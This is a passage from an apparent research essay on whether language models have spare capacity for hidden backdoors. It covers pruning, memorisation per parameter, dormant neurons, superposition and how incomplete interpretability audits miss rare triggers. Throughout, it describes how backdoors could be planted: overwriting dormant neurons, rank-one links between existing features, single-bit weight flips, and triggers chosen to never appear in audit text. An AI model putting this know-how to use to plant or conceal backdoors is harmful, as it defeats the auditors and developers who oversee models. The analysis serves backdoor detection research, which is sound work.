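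### Subnetworks hidden in random networks

A random network can contain subnetworks that are accurate without any training. One large random image network, for example, contained a subnetwork as accurate as a trained ResNet-34. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis generalises this observation. It holds that, for any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs about as well. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof.

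This proof required an impractically large random network. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced the required size by using sums of random weights. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.55 and the random network has weights of 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.68 and 0.12. The closest single weight is off by 0.28, but 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.12 = 0.54, which is off by only 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so the smallest achievable error shrinks exponentially as the number of random weights grows.

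Pensia and colleagues consider target networks with *l* layers of width *d* whose weight matrices do not amplify their inputs. They use a random network that is twice as deep and wider by a factor proportional to log(*dl*/ε). With high probability, the same random network can be pruned to imitate any of these targets, with an error of at most ε on all inputs up to a fixed size.

Some of those targets have backdoors, so a large enough random network contains subnetworks with every backdoor that fits into the smaller shape. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) shows that a random network with *m* parameters contains approximations, to within an error of ε, of all targets with up to about *m*/log₂(1/ε) parameters, up to a constant factor. For an error of 0.001, that is about *m*/10. Describing *m*/10 weights to a precision of ten bits each takes *m* bits. The list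 of which weights to keep also takes *m* bits, one for each weight in the random network. The list can therefore hold the whole description of the target, and the random weights only supply the values to choose from.

The theorems show that deleting weights can be enough to create a function, at least in a random network. They give no reason to expect working backdoors in networks that nobody has edited, because the weights outside a subnetwork also affect the full network's output, and a trigger in the input cannot delete them. The theorems also do not address whether a trained network could gain another function while keeping its ordinary one.

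Finding a particular subnetwork is also hard. Pensia and colleagues note that the search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) states that reliably extracting accurate subnetworks remains difficult.

The result is much weaker when pruning removes whole neurons. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, proved that imitating even one ReLU neuron to within an error of ε by deleting neurons from a random layer takes a number of neurons roughly proportional to 1/ε. Reducing the error tenfold requires about ten times as many neurons, whereas weight pruning needs only a fixed number of extra ones. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the weight-pruning theorem to attention layers and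 to transformers, the usual design for language models, but only for transformers without their usual normalisation layers.

### How far language models can be pruned

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so the standard pruning methods of 2023 avoided it. The best known, SparseGPT and Wanda, prune the model layer by layer and are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original. Removing half of the weights with these methods lowered accuracy only slightly. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 59.67% to 56.31% with SparseGPT and to 55.78% with Wanda.

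These methods fail beyond about 70% sparsity, and many researchers took this to be a limit of the models themselves. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned well past that level by removing weights gradually while training continued. They scored weights with an approximation of the 1989 formula, ranked the weights of all layers together, and removed them in 50 steps during the first half of the additional training.

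The usual measure in this field is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were:

| Weights removed | Perplexity, SparseGPT without retraining | Perplexity, Jang and colleagues | Average accuracy on seven tests, Jang and colleagues |
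|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 | 59.67% |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.52 | 52.06% |
| 90% | 1,514 | 11.60 | 42.34% |
| 95% | 5,619 | 13.48 | 39.71% |
| 99% | no usable value | 19.67 | 37.84% |

The results in the last column look worse than the perplexities suggest. The SparseGPT model with a perplexity of 1,514 can barely predict text, yet it still averages 32.38% accuracy on the same tests. Compared with that baseline, the model with 1% of its weights has lost most of what the tests measure.

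Reasoning suffers even earlier. When Jang and colleagues removed 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base, perplexity rose only from 6.93 to 9.00, but accuracy on a set of school word problems fell from 87.64% to 28.05%. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. The pruned model correctly calculated $400 for the normal hours and an overtime rate of $12 an hour, but then added $12 instead of $60 for the overtime. With 95% of the weights removed, the model repeated fragments of the question.

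A similar problem appears when researchers remove whole neurons. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes mathematics and programming models that lost between 5% and 35% of their neurons. Accuracy fell only mildly at the lower end, but with more pruning the models often failed to stop writing. Some wrote the correct answer before getting stuck, and those cases were still scored as correct. How redundant a network seems therefore depends heavily on which abilities researchers test.

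### How much a weight can store

Measuring free storage takes a different kind of experiment. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. If a sequence could be compressed to 200 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model had stored the other 504.

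As the researchers added sequences, the total stored in a model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This limit was similar across models of different sizes, up to about 20 million parameters. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. Morris and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to use the weights.

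Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work that found that models store about 2 bits per parameter when learning made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter when the model had to memorise random labels. Storage per parameter therefore varies with what the network has to remember and how it learns.

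At 0.78 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could store roughly 6 to 29 billion bits, far more than the 2.8 million bits that describe the seven-neuron edit by Zeng and colleagues. But much of that storage may already be in use, because a large model is trained on much more text than it could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of an eight-billion-parameter model that occupies 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text.

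A model can take in new information even after such training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how many bits of random text small LoRA matrices could add to existing language models. The highest figure, again a lower bound, was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a trained adapter to the original weights doesn't enlarge the model, so a trained model's weights can encode more than they did. However, the paper measured only what the model gained, and new information may displace old information.

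### Dormant neurons in two language models

Zeng and colleagues made the most direct measurement of a model's spare capacity for a backdoor. Before overwriting any neurons, they looked for ones the model could do without.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers measured each last-layer neuron's contribution at about 2.5 million positions in clean text and recorded its maximum. They kept the 256 neurons with the smallest maximums. They then built a set from these one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that changed the model's predictions least when suppressed along with those already in the set. They tested the set on 20,000 positions from other texts.

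They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives a token the probability *p* before suppression and *q* after it, the divergence is

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where the sum covers all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was undecided between two words at 50:50 and is now at 52:48, the divergence is about 0.0008.

With 128 neurons suppressed, the average divergence stayed below 0.001 in both Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B. Zeng and colleagues do not report this result for Gemma-4-31B, the third model they studied. Their backdoors needed seven neurons in Nemotron and six in Qwen, so each model had at least 18 times as many dormant neurons in one layer as the backdoor used. The true number of dormant neurons may be higher, since the researchers considered only 256 candidates to save computing time.

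The average can be this small even if the change is large at a few positions. Suppose that suppressing the neurons cut the probability of a nearly certain word to 0.7% at two of the 20,000 positions and changed nothing elsewhere. The divergence would be about 5 at each of those two positions, but the average would be 0.0005. Choosing neurons by their largest contribution makes such cases less likely, because a neuron that contributed a lot at even one recorded position would probably have missed the shortlist.

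That precaution works only for the kinds of text in the recordings. Zeng and colleagues point out that a neuron is dormant only relative to the inputs measured, and that a neuron inactive on short prompts may become active during a longer task. The measurement shows that an attacker could use these neurons without noticeable damage. It cannot rule out that some were already in use, because a neuron that served only an existing backdoor would have been among the least active.

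### Indispensable weights and rare inputs

Some single weights matter a great deal, although pruning results can give the impression that none do. Mengxia Yu and others (2025) called these super weights and found that removing one can raise a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, setting the super weights to zero raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024.

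In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activity in all 1,000 varied text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. In five other models, they removed weights chosen for their size and saw no effect. They conclude that removing super weights does not damage every language model. But they did not use activity spikes to find the weights in those five models, so the null results may mean only that size is a poor way to find super weights.

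In one set of experiments, training only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions lowered accuracy from 60.65% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, about 0.0003% of the model, raised it to 64.18%. The gain is modest and on a task the model could already do, but it shows that adjusting a tiny, arbitrary selection of weights can usefully change behaviour.

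Super weights matter on nearly every input, but other weights matter on only a few, and removing those barely changes average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared image classifiers with very different numbers of weights. The classifiers had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images.

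This can be serious in medical imaging. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that pruning generally harmed classifiers' recognition of rare diseases earlier and more than their recognition of common ones. The pattern held across datasets, network designs and pruning methods, though some diseases were exceptions. If a disease appears in 20 of 10,000 test scans, a classifier that now misses all 20 loses at most 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy.

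The study's explanation is that common diseases appear often in training, so the network develops several overlapping ways to recognise them, but fewer for rare ones. If this is right, a network may have a lot of redundancy for common inputs and almost none for unusual ones.

Language models can lose unusual details in a similar way. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), pruned models that controlled household devices lost the specifics of a request before its general intent. Heavy pruning also made some models refuse requests too often. All the models belonged to the Qwen family, so other families may fail differently.

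### Room available and room needed

The reason that pruning can miss such losses is visible in what it measures:

average loss from pruning = Σ *p*(*x*) × (error on *x* after pruning − error on *x* before)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of the test data that consists of input *x*. This share is small for a rare disease and zero for an input with an unknown trigger. A part that researchers can remove without measurable loss may be idle, duplicate another part, or be needed for inputs that the test data lack. Some early defences against backdoors relied on the last possibility and pruned neurons that clean data rarely activated.

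For an attacker, however, being removable on average is enough. Overwriting such a part leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, whether or not the part had some rare use. The relevant comparison is between the room that researchers have found and the room that a backdoor needs, in the same units:

| Unit | Room found | Room a backdoor used |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer neurons, Nemotron-Terminal-8B | at least 128 | 7 |
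| Last-layer neurons, Qwen3.6-27B | at least 128 | 6 |
| Weights, language models with 7 to 8 billion | about half, for a loss of 3 to 4 points of accuracy | about 0.001% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence because they compare spare capacity with the capacity a trigger needs in the same layer of the same model. The third row takes its two figures from different models, but the figures are so far apart that this hardly matters.

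Even a network pruned as far as possible may still have room for a backdoor. The smallest winning ticket that matched the original digit classifier had about 9,600 weights. The smallest edit that GPT-6 Astra made to a similar classifier changed six weights, which would be about 0.06% of that ticket. Nobody seems to have tried this edit on a winning ticket, and it might do more damage there. But a network would need to have extremely little spare capacity to leave no room for a six-weight change.

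The comparison is much closer for backdoors that a network learns in training. In the two language models examined in SafeSeek, the circuits that could produce a backdoor on their own contained 1.2% to 8.9% of all neurons. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* found mild damage when models lost small shares of their neurons, starting at 5%. A circuit at the upper end of SafeSeek's range might not fit into redundant neurons alone, and might have to share some neurons with the model's ordinary functions.

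## Whether an explained component can hold a second function

The theory of superposition explains how neurons can share work and what the drawbacks are. This is a reason to doubt premise 2, that a component with a role has no room for another. If premise 2 is right, a backdoor cannot share neurons with a network's ordinary functions.

### More features than dimensions

A layer of *m* neurons outputs *m* numbers, which together define an arrow in *m*-dimensional space. Each feature has its own direction in that space, and the network records that a feature is present by adding an arrow in that direction. A later neuron reads the feature by taking a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, with weights that match the feature's direction.

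If two features are stored along perpendicular directions, reading one picks up nothing from the other. But a space of *m* dimensions has only *m* mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more than *m* features must let some directions overlap, and each reading then includes a little of other features. Researchers call this error "interference".

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with the value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to its neighbour's reading. If both are present with the value 1, each reading is 1.31 instead of 1. Directions two steps apart are separated by 144°, so the interference is cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

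Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned this pentagon in training and used ReLU to filter out the interference. Suppose the later neurons subtract 0.31 from each reading, apply ReLU and multiply by 1.45. When only the first feature is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neurons turn these into 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which recovers all five feature values from two dimensions without error.

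The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first and third are both present, each reads only 0.19, which becomes zero, so both are lost. The second feature is absent but reads 0.62, which becomes 0.45, so it wrongly appears to be present.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.1% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more coincide in 81%. When features were common, the trained networks gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and left out the rest, but they represented more of them when features were rare.

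Larger spaces are far roomier than the pentagon suggests. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, gives a limit on the packing. To recover *n* features of which at most *k* are present at once, the number of dimensions must be

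*m* = Ω(*k* log(*n*/*k*)),

where Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". For a million features with 20 present at once, the expression comes to about 216. For two million features it comes to about 230. The length of the list hardly matters compared with the number of features present at the same time.

A neuron reads its inputs with a single weighted sum, so it can't use the elaborate recovery methods that this bound allows. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved that reading features accurately with weighted sums, for every combination of *k* features, requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly with *k*² instead of *k*. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) showed that the number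 of dimensions can grow in proportion to *k* if the readings only have to be accurate with high probability for a given combination.

A network could therefore recover its features accurately on typical inputs but poorly on a few unusual combinations, which an attacker can choose. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. They were cautious about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks.

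### Why a trigger is cheap to store

If every feature is present with probability *p*, about *pn* of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues used this to restate the bound as *m* = Ω(*np* log(1/*p*)), or *p* log(1/*p*) dimensions per feature. By this measure, a feature present in one input in a thousand needs about 0.007 of a dimension, and a feature present in one in a billion needs about 0.00000002.

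The bound assumes that all features are equally rare, so it only roughly estimates how much capacity a very rare feature needs when added to more common ones. Such a feature needs little because it is usually absent, and an absent feature adds an arrow of length zero, which interferes with nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls rare features natural candidates for superposition, but says that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

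Ordinary features can also interfere with the trigger's reading and set off the backdoor. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 20 features are present, each with the value 1 and a random direction. Their combined interference is typically about 0.07, while the trigger itself adds 1, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would almost never fire by accident. Real features do not point in random directions, however, and a trigger that resembles something common would cause more false alarms.

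Rarity can also work against a trigger, because representing a feature that almost never occurs does little to reduce the training loss. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, the others moved closer to it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

This supports premise 2 for triggers that might arise by chance, but much less so for planted ones. An attacker who alters the training data makes the trigger common during training, as in the SafeSeek study, and rare only when people use the network. An attacker who edits the weights afterwards avoids the pressure of training.

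### Computing with shared neurons

Stored features have no effect until neurons use them in a computation. A defender of premise 2 could therefore accept that features share space but still argue that each neuron can carry out only one computation.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with absolute values. The six-neuron network described earlier used two neurons for each number, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 numbers. They trained a 40-neuron network to compute 100 absolute values. When most of the numbers were zero on any given input, the network learned to compute more absolute values than it had neurons. The answers were approximate, and many neurons took part in several computations.

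The sharing was often unequal, with many neurons having a large weight for a "primary" feature and small weights for one or more "secondary" features. For example, a neuron might have incoming weights of 2 for *x*₁ and −½ for *x*₂, and outgoing weights of ½ and 2 to the corresponding answers. If *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 2, which contributes the correct 1 to the first answer but a spurious 4 to the second. Another neuron has to cancel the 4. If *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = −1, the neuron outputs only 0.5, which contributes the correct 1 to the second answer and a harmless 0.25 to the first.

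An auditor who labels this neuron by the inputs that activate it most will record the first number and miss the second. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in real language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other inputs.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) suggests that training can produce neurons with several meanings even when the network has enough capacity to do without them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore cautions that such neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when perpendicular feature directions are rotated so that they no longer line up with individual neurons, each neuron responds to several features, but the features still don't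 interfere. The cause doesn't matter for premise 2, because one neuron serves several functions with or without superposition.

Entire networks can share weights too. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of parameters and retrieved them individually. Each model could train for thousands of steps without interfering much with the others.

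### When a network is full

Adler and Shavit (2024) derived a limit on sharing, mainly by counting, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network has to compute many conjunctions, each of the form "feature A and feature B are both present". With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one conjunction takes about 19 bits. The weights must contain those bits, because only the weights distinguish a network that computes one set of conjunctions from a network that computes another.

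A layer that connects *N* neurons to *N* others has *N*² weights. Adler and Shavit put the maximum number of new features it can compute on the order of *N*²/log *N*, and they designed networks that come close to this limit. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about 1.4 million features, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor.

A trigger circuit may involve more than one conjunction. *Circuits in Superposition* considers small networks of any kind that share one large network, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects errors in its mathematics. If each small circuit is *d* neurons wide, the large network is *D* neurons wide and at most *z* circuits are active at once, the number that fit is roughly

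*T* ≈ *D*²/(*z*²*d*²).

The table applies this formula, and a similar one for storage, to circuits four neurons wide with ten active at once. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the growth from one row to the next is meaningful.

| Width of the large network | Circuits with neurons of their own | Circuits that share neurons | Features of the same width, stored but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
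| 4,096 | 1,024 | about 10,500 | about 90,000 |
| 8,192 | 2,048 | about 42,000 | about 33 billion |

Doubling a network's width quadruples the number of circuits it can hold, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially with width. Arguing from the number of storable features therefore overestimates how many functions the network can hold.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the formula in practice. The researchers set the weights of a network 1,000 neurons wide by hand so that it contained 557 circuits, each of which rotated a pair of numbers several times in a row. Only 250 such circuits would have fit if they did not share neurons. Each neuron served about 13 circuits on average.

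This network was already making large errors. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 did better than a trivial guess for the first two rotations, but at least one did not for the third. With three active at once, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the errors were large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons produced further errors, and the noise grew much faster than the theory predicted.

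Even an inactive circuit adds to this noise, because its weights still let through stray signals from active circuits. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit grows with √(*zTd*²/*D*²), where *T* counts every circuit, however rarely it runs. A trigger circuit that rarely runs therefore still adds to this error, but adding one circuit to 557 raises it by only about 0.09%.

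Real networks may hold far fewer circuits than they could. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, an old language model, into independent rank-one pieces, which rarely outnumbered the neurons in a layer. Bushnaq doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight, and notes that this would be good news for interpretability because there would be fewer circuits to understand. It would also leave more room for an additional circuit, such as a backdoor.

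The limits on how much a network can fit are better established than the explanations of how it shares neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical designs generally rely on most weights being close to zero, whereas its small network, trained on conjunctions, developed dense connections, so trained networks may share neurons in ways nobody has yet described.

### A trigger made of two known features

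A backdoor may not need a new feature. Suppose a language model already has one feature that detects texts dated 2027 or later and another that makes it write careless code. A backdoor that triggers careless code from 2027 onwards then needs only a link between the two. In the simplest case, this link is a rank-one change to a weight matrix that maps the date feature's direction to the careless-code direction.

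After the change, the date feature still detects dates and the other feature still produces careless code. Every entry in an auditor's list of features remains correct, and the list gains no entries. The steering vector that made Gemma 3 choose risky options seems to have worked similarly.

The links between features are much harder to list than the features themselves. A million features allow about a trillion links from one feature to another, yet specifying one link takes only about 40 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, about 11 parameters could store that much. An auditor also can't just look for nonzero connections, because when directions overlap, nearly every feature slightly influences every other. The auditor must therefore decide which influences are strong enough to matter.

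The trigger might instead be a combination, such as a late date together with a request for code. The network may already compute that combination without using it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features at once. Each neuron receives a random selection of features and responds when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both feature A and feature B gives a good estimate of whether both are present, because their other features differ from neuron to neuron.

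They then proved that a weighted sum can also read every such conjunction from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. They concluded that researchers may be able to detect a concept inside a network even if no later layer uses it. An attacker would then only have to connect the conjunction to an output.

The proof is of little use for layers of realistic size. For the designed layer, the required width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. With 1,000 features, this power alone is about five million, ten times the number of neurons needed to assign one to each pair of features. The true requirement may be far smaller, but the theorem does not establish that. The results also assume that each feature is either present or absent and that only a few are present at once.

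*The Ball and the Box* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for layers that are very wide compared with the number of features present at once. If such a layer can reliably recover its features, computing conjunctions of them takes no extra capacity. However, setting the neurons' thresholds at the midpoint reduces the number of features the layer can tolerate to its fourth root, for example from a million to about 32.

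Real models sometimes have a simple switch that controls a complicated mechanism. A comment under *Rotations in Superposition* cites research by Ferrando and colleagues, who found that language models have features for whether they recognise a name, and that these features control whether the models look up facts about it. According to the comment, a single first-layer neuron handles this recognition in GPT-2 Small. A backdoor that reused such a mechanism might need to change only the switch.

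*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that different backdoors use overlapping mechanisms. It compares three backdoors and selects the features that appear in at least two of them. A shared feature is unlikely to represent any one trigger, and it could well have an ordinary role and an accurate label.

### What a label leaves open

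Descriptions of neurons are usually much shorter than the weights they describe. For example, a filter for vertical edges might cover a patch of three by three pixels, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 in each row. "Detects vertical edges" would still be a fair label if each weight moved by up to 0.1 in either direction. With 8-bit weights in steps of 0.008, that allows about 25 values per weight and 25⁹, or nearly four trillion, versions of the filter. Choosing one of them takes about 42 bits, whereas specifying which bit OneFlip flips in a ResNet-18 takes only 28.

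Small deviations in a neuron's weights can together give it a second function if it has many inputs. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each 1 or −1, and every weight differs by 0.01 from the value expected from the neuron's label. On inputs unrelated to the pattern of deviations, the differences mostly cancel and typically change the weighted sum by about 0.64, but they change it by about 41 when the signs of the inputs all match those of the deviations.

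A label that describes what excites a neuron doesn't describe how the neuron's output affects the rest of the network. OneFlip exploits this by changing only an outgoing weight, so an auditor's label for the neuron could be accurate both before and after the flip.

### Whether the list of features ever ends

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a network has a definite set of features, which researchers could in principle finish listing. That assumption is doubtful. A network could represent the days of the year with 12 features for months and 31 for days of the month, or with 366 features for individual dates. A tool that can freely add features to its list may produce the longer list even when the network uses the shorter one. In the extreme, it could list a separate feature for every training example, which would be complete in a sense but explain nothing.

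Adler and Shavit cite an effort that identified about 12 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short". A longer list may not be more complete, because the tools can split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues also describe tools that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A good score therefore does not show that a list matches how the network itself divides things up.

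Some of a network's behavior may not correspond to any feature. A pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no part of it represents the rule that order doesn't matter. The rule follows from how all the steps work together. A network's response to a trigger could likewise come from many steps combining on certain inputs, without any component that represents "the trigger is present".

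A feature's role can also depend on the calculation that uses it. A feature for plural nouns might help choose a verb in one sentence and estimate a quantity in another. Other features may hold intermediate results, such as a count of completed steps, which make no sense as descriptions of the text. Labels based on typical examples would miss these roles.

A list of features is still useful for finding a suspicious feature, as long as the list contains it. But to conclude that a network has no trigger, researchers need to know that the list is complete, which requires a clear idea of what a complete list would be.

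### The version of the premise that survives

Cammarata's audits and Shone and Dunlap's measurements give premise 2 some support, because they suggest that most neurons have one main function. But premise 2 is about what neurons could do, not what they usually do. If most neurons have only one function, the network may have a lot of unused capacity.

Any addition to a network at full capacity would reduce its performance. If an auditor could show that a network was at its limit, unchanged performance would later be evidence that nothing had been added. But the loss from one more circuit could be tiny, as in the network with 557 circuits. Elhage and colleagues also argue that training should settle at a level of superposition where small changes barely affect the error. They concluded that developers could remove a little superposition with almost no loss in performance, and by the same reasoning,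 adding a little would cause almost no loss either.

Developers could instead try to train the extra functions away. In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition by penalising the total activity of the neurons, which removed features below a certain level of importance. The networks became less accurate, and the researchers expected a large loss of performance in real models. The penalty would also tend to spare a backdoor planted through altered training examples, because the backdoor is important for fitting those examples. Nor would it prevent someone from adding a backdoor later by editing the weights.

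Premise 2 is therefore false for labels such as "detects edges" or "responds to dates", which can fit a neuron whether or not it has a second function. It is true for an explanation that accounts for the exact value of every weight and for how the weights work together on every input. Any second function would follow from those values, so the explanation would already include it, however much spare capacity the neuron had.

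## How complete an explanation would have to be

Premise 1 is that researchers have identified the role of every component of the network in its ordinary behaviour. Existing explanations are approximations, and an approximation can rule out a backdoor only if omitting the backdoor would cause a noticeable error.

### Measuring the share explained

To test an explanation of a component, researchers usually replace the component with a program that does only what they think it does. If they think an attention head copies names from earlier in the text, they write a short program that copies those names, run the model with the program in place of the head, and measure how much of its performance the model keeps.

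For language models, good performance means a low loss. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. If *L* is the average loss,

share explained = (*L* removed − *L* described) / (*L* removed − *L* original).

The three losses come from the model without the component, with the description in its place, and unaltered.

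The share a description explains depends heavily on how researchers remove the component. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats, and replacing one layer with a description raises it to 2.5. If setting the layer's output to zero raises the loss to 12, the description explains (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2) = 95%. If researchers instead set the output to its average value, the loss might rise only to 3, and the same description would explain 50%.

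Lucius Bushnaq prefers to judge an explanation by how much training compute it would take to produce a model with the same loss. Training lowers the loss quickly at first and then very slowly, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. Sparse autoencoders do badly by this measure. The best one Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI in 2024 and splits GPT-4's internal state into 16 million features. When those features replaced the internal state at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq guessed that most other autoencoders preserve the equivalent of 1% to 10% of the training compute, or less.

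The same measured error can also mean that more circuits are missing in a larger model. Bushnaq imagines destroying 95% of a model's circuits. GPT-2's predictions might then look quite different, but the remaining 5% of GPT-4's circuits might still get most common words roughly right.

### Why an average misses a rare trigger

Suppose an explanation of a language model is perfect except that it leaves out a backdoor. The trigger occurs once in a billion tokens. When it does, the model writes the attacker's word, to which the explanation gives a probability of about two in a billion. That is an error of 20 nats, because e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹. The effect on the average is

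20 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00000002 nats per token.

An explanation with an average error of 0.02 nats would be extremely good by current standards, but that error is a million times larger than the one the backdoor causes. If removing the explained components would raise the loss by 10 nats, an error of 0.02 nats means that 99.8% is explained. That share would have to reach 99.9999998% for the backdoor to account for all the remaining error.

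This calculation compares the explanation with the model's own output. Researchers often measure the loss on human-written text instead, where the attacker's word is usually wrong, so an explanation that leaves out the backdoor would score slightly better than one that includes it.

Researchers could look for the largest error instead of the average. An error of 20 nats would stand out, but only if the test text contained the trigger. If a trigger occurs once per billion tokens, a sample of 100 million tokens has about a 10% chance of containing it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about three billion tokens. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text.

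Counting explained components seems more promising, but explaining 99% of neurons could still miss a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The unexplained 1% of that layer would be about 120 neurons, enough to include all seven. If those 120 were a random sample, the chance of this would be about one in 100 trillion. But unexplained neurons tend to be ones that rarely activate, as neurons that serve only a backdoor do, so the real chance is probably higher.

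### The debate over 99%

The online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) includes a debate about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. The participants were Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that published it.

Shlegeris argued that an explanation can score highly without covering anything that makes a model capable. If the baseline is a model whose components researchers have replaced with their averages, even GPT-2 Small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss, because much of that improvement comes from basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation of GPT-4 that covered only what GPT-2 Small can do would therefore score highly.

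Greenblatt measured an explanation's completeness by how much of GPT-4's advantage over a simple baseline it recovers. The baseline predicts text using only how common each word is, or which words tend to follow which. By a rough calculation, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of this advantage describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt therefore wanted about 99%, and worried that an explanation recovering 90% would cover only abilities that posed no danger.

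Nanda doubted that interpretability needs a 99% complete explanation to be useful, and expected models to be too messy for anyone to reach that level. Nanda also suggested that GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. But Nanda expected that the proposal to rule out a deceptive feature by listing every feature would require around 99.9%, and was fairly pessimistic about it.

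If the baseline is 10 nats worse than the model, an explanation that recovers 99.9% of that gap still leaves an error of 0.01 nats. That is the error 500,000 separate backdoors would cause if each had a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens. Meeting either threshold would therefore not show whether a model has a rare trigger.

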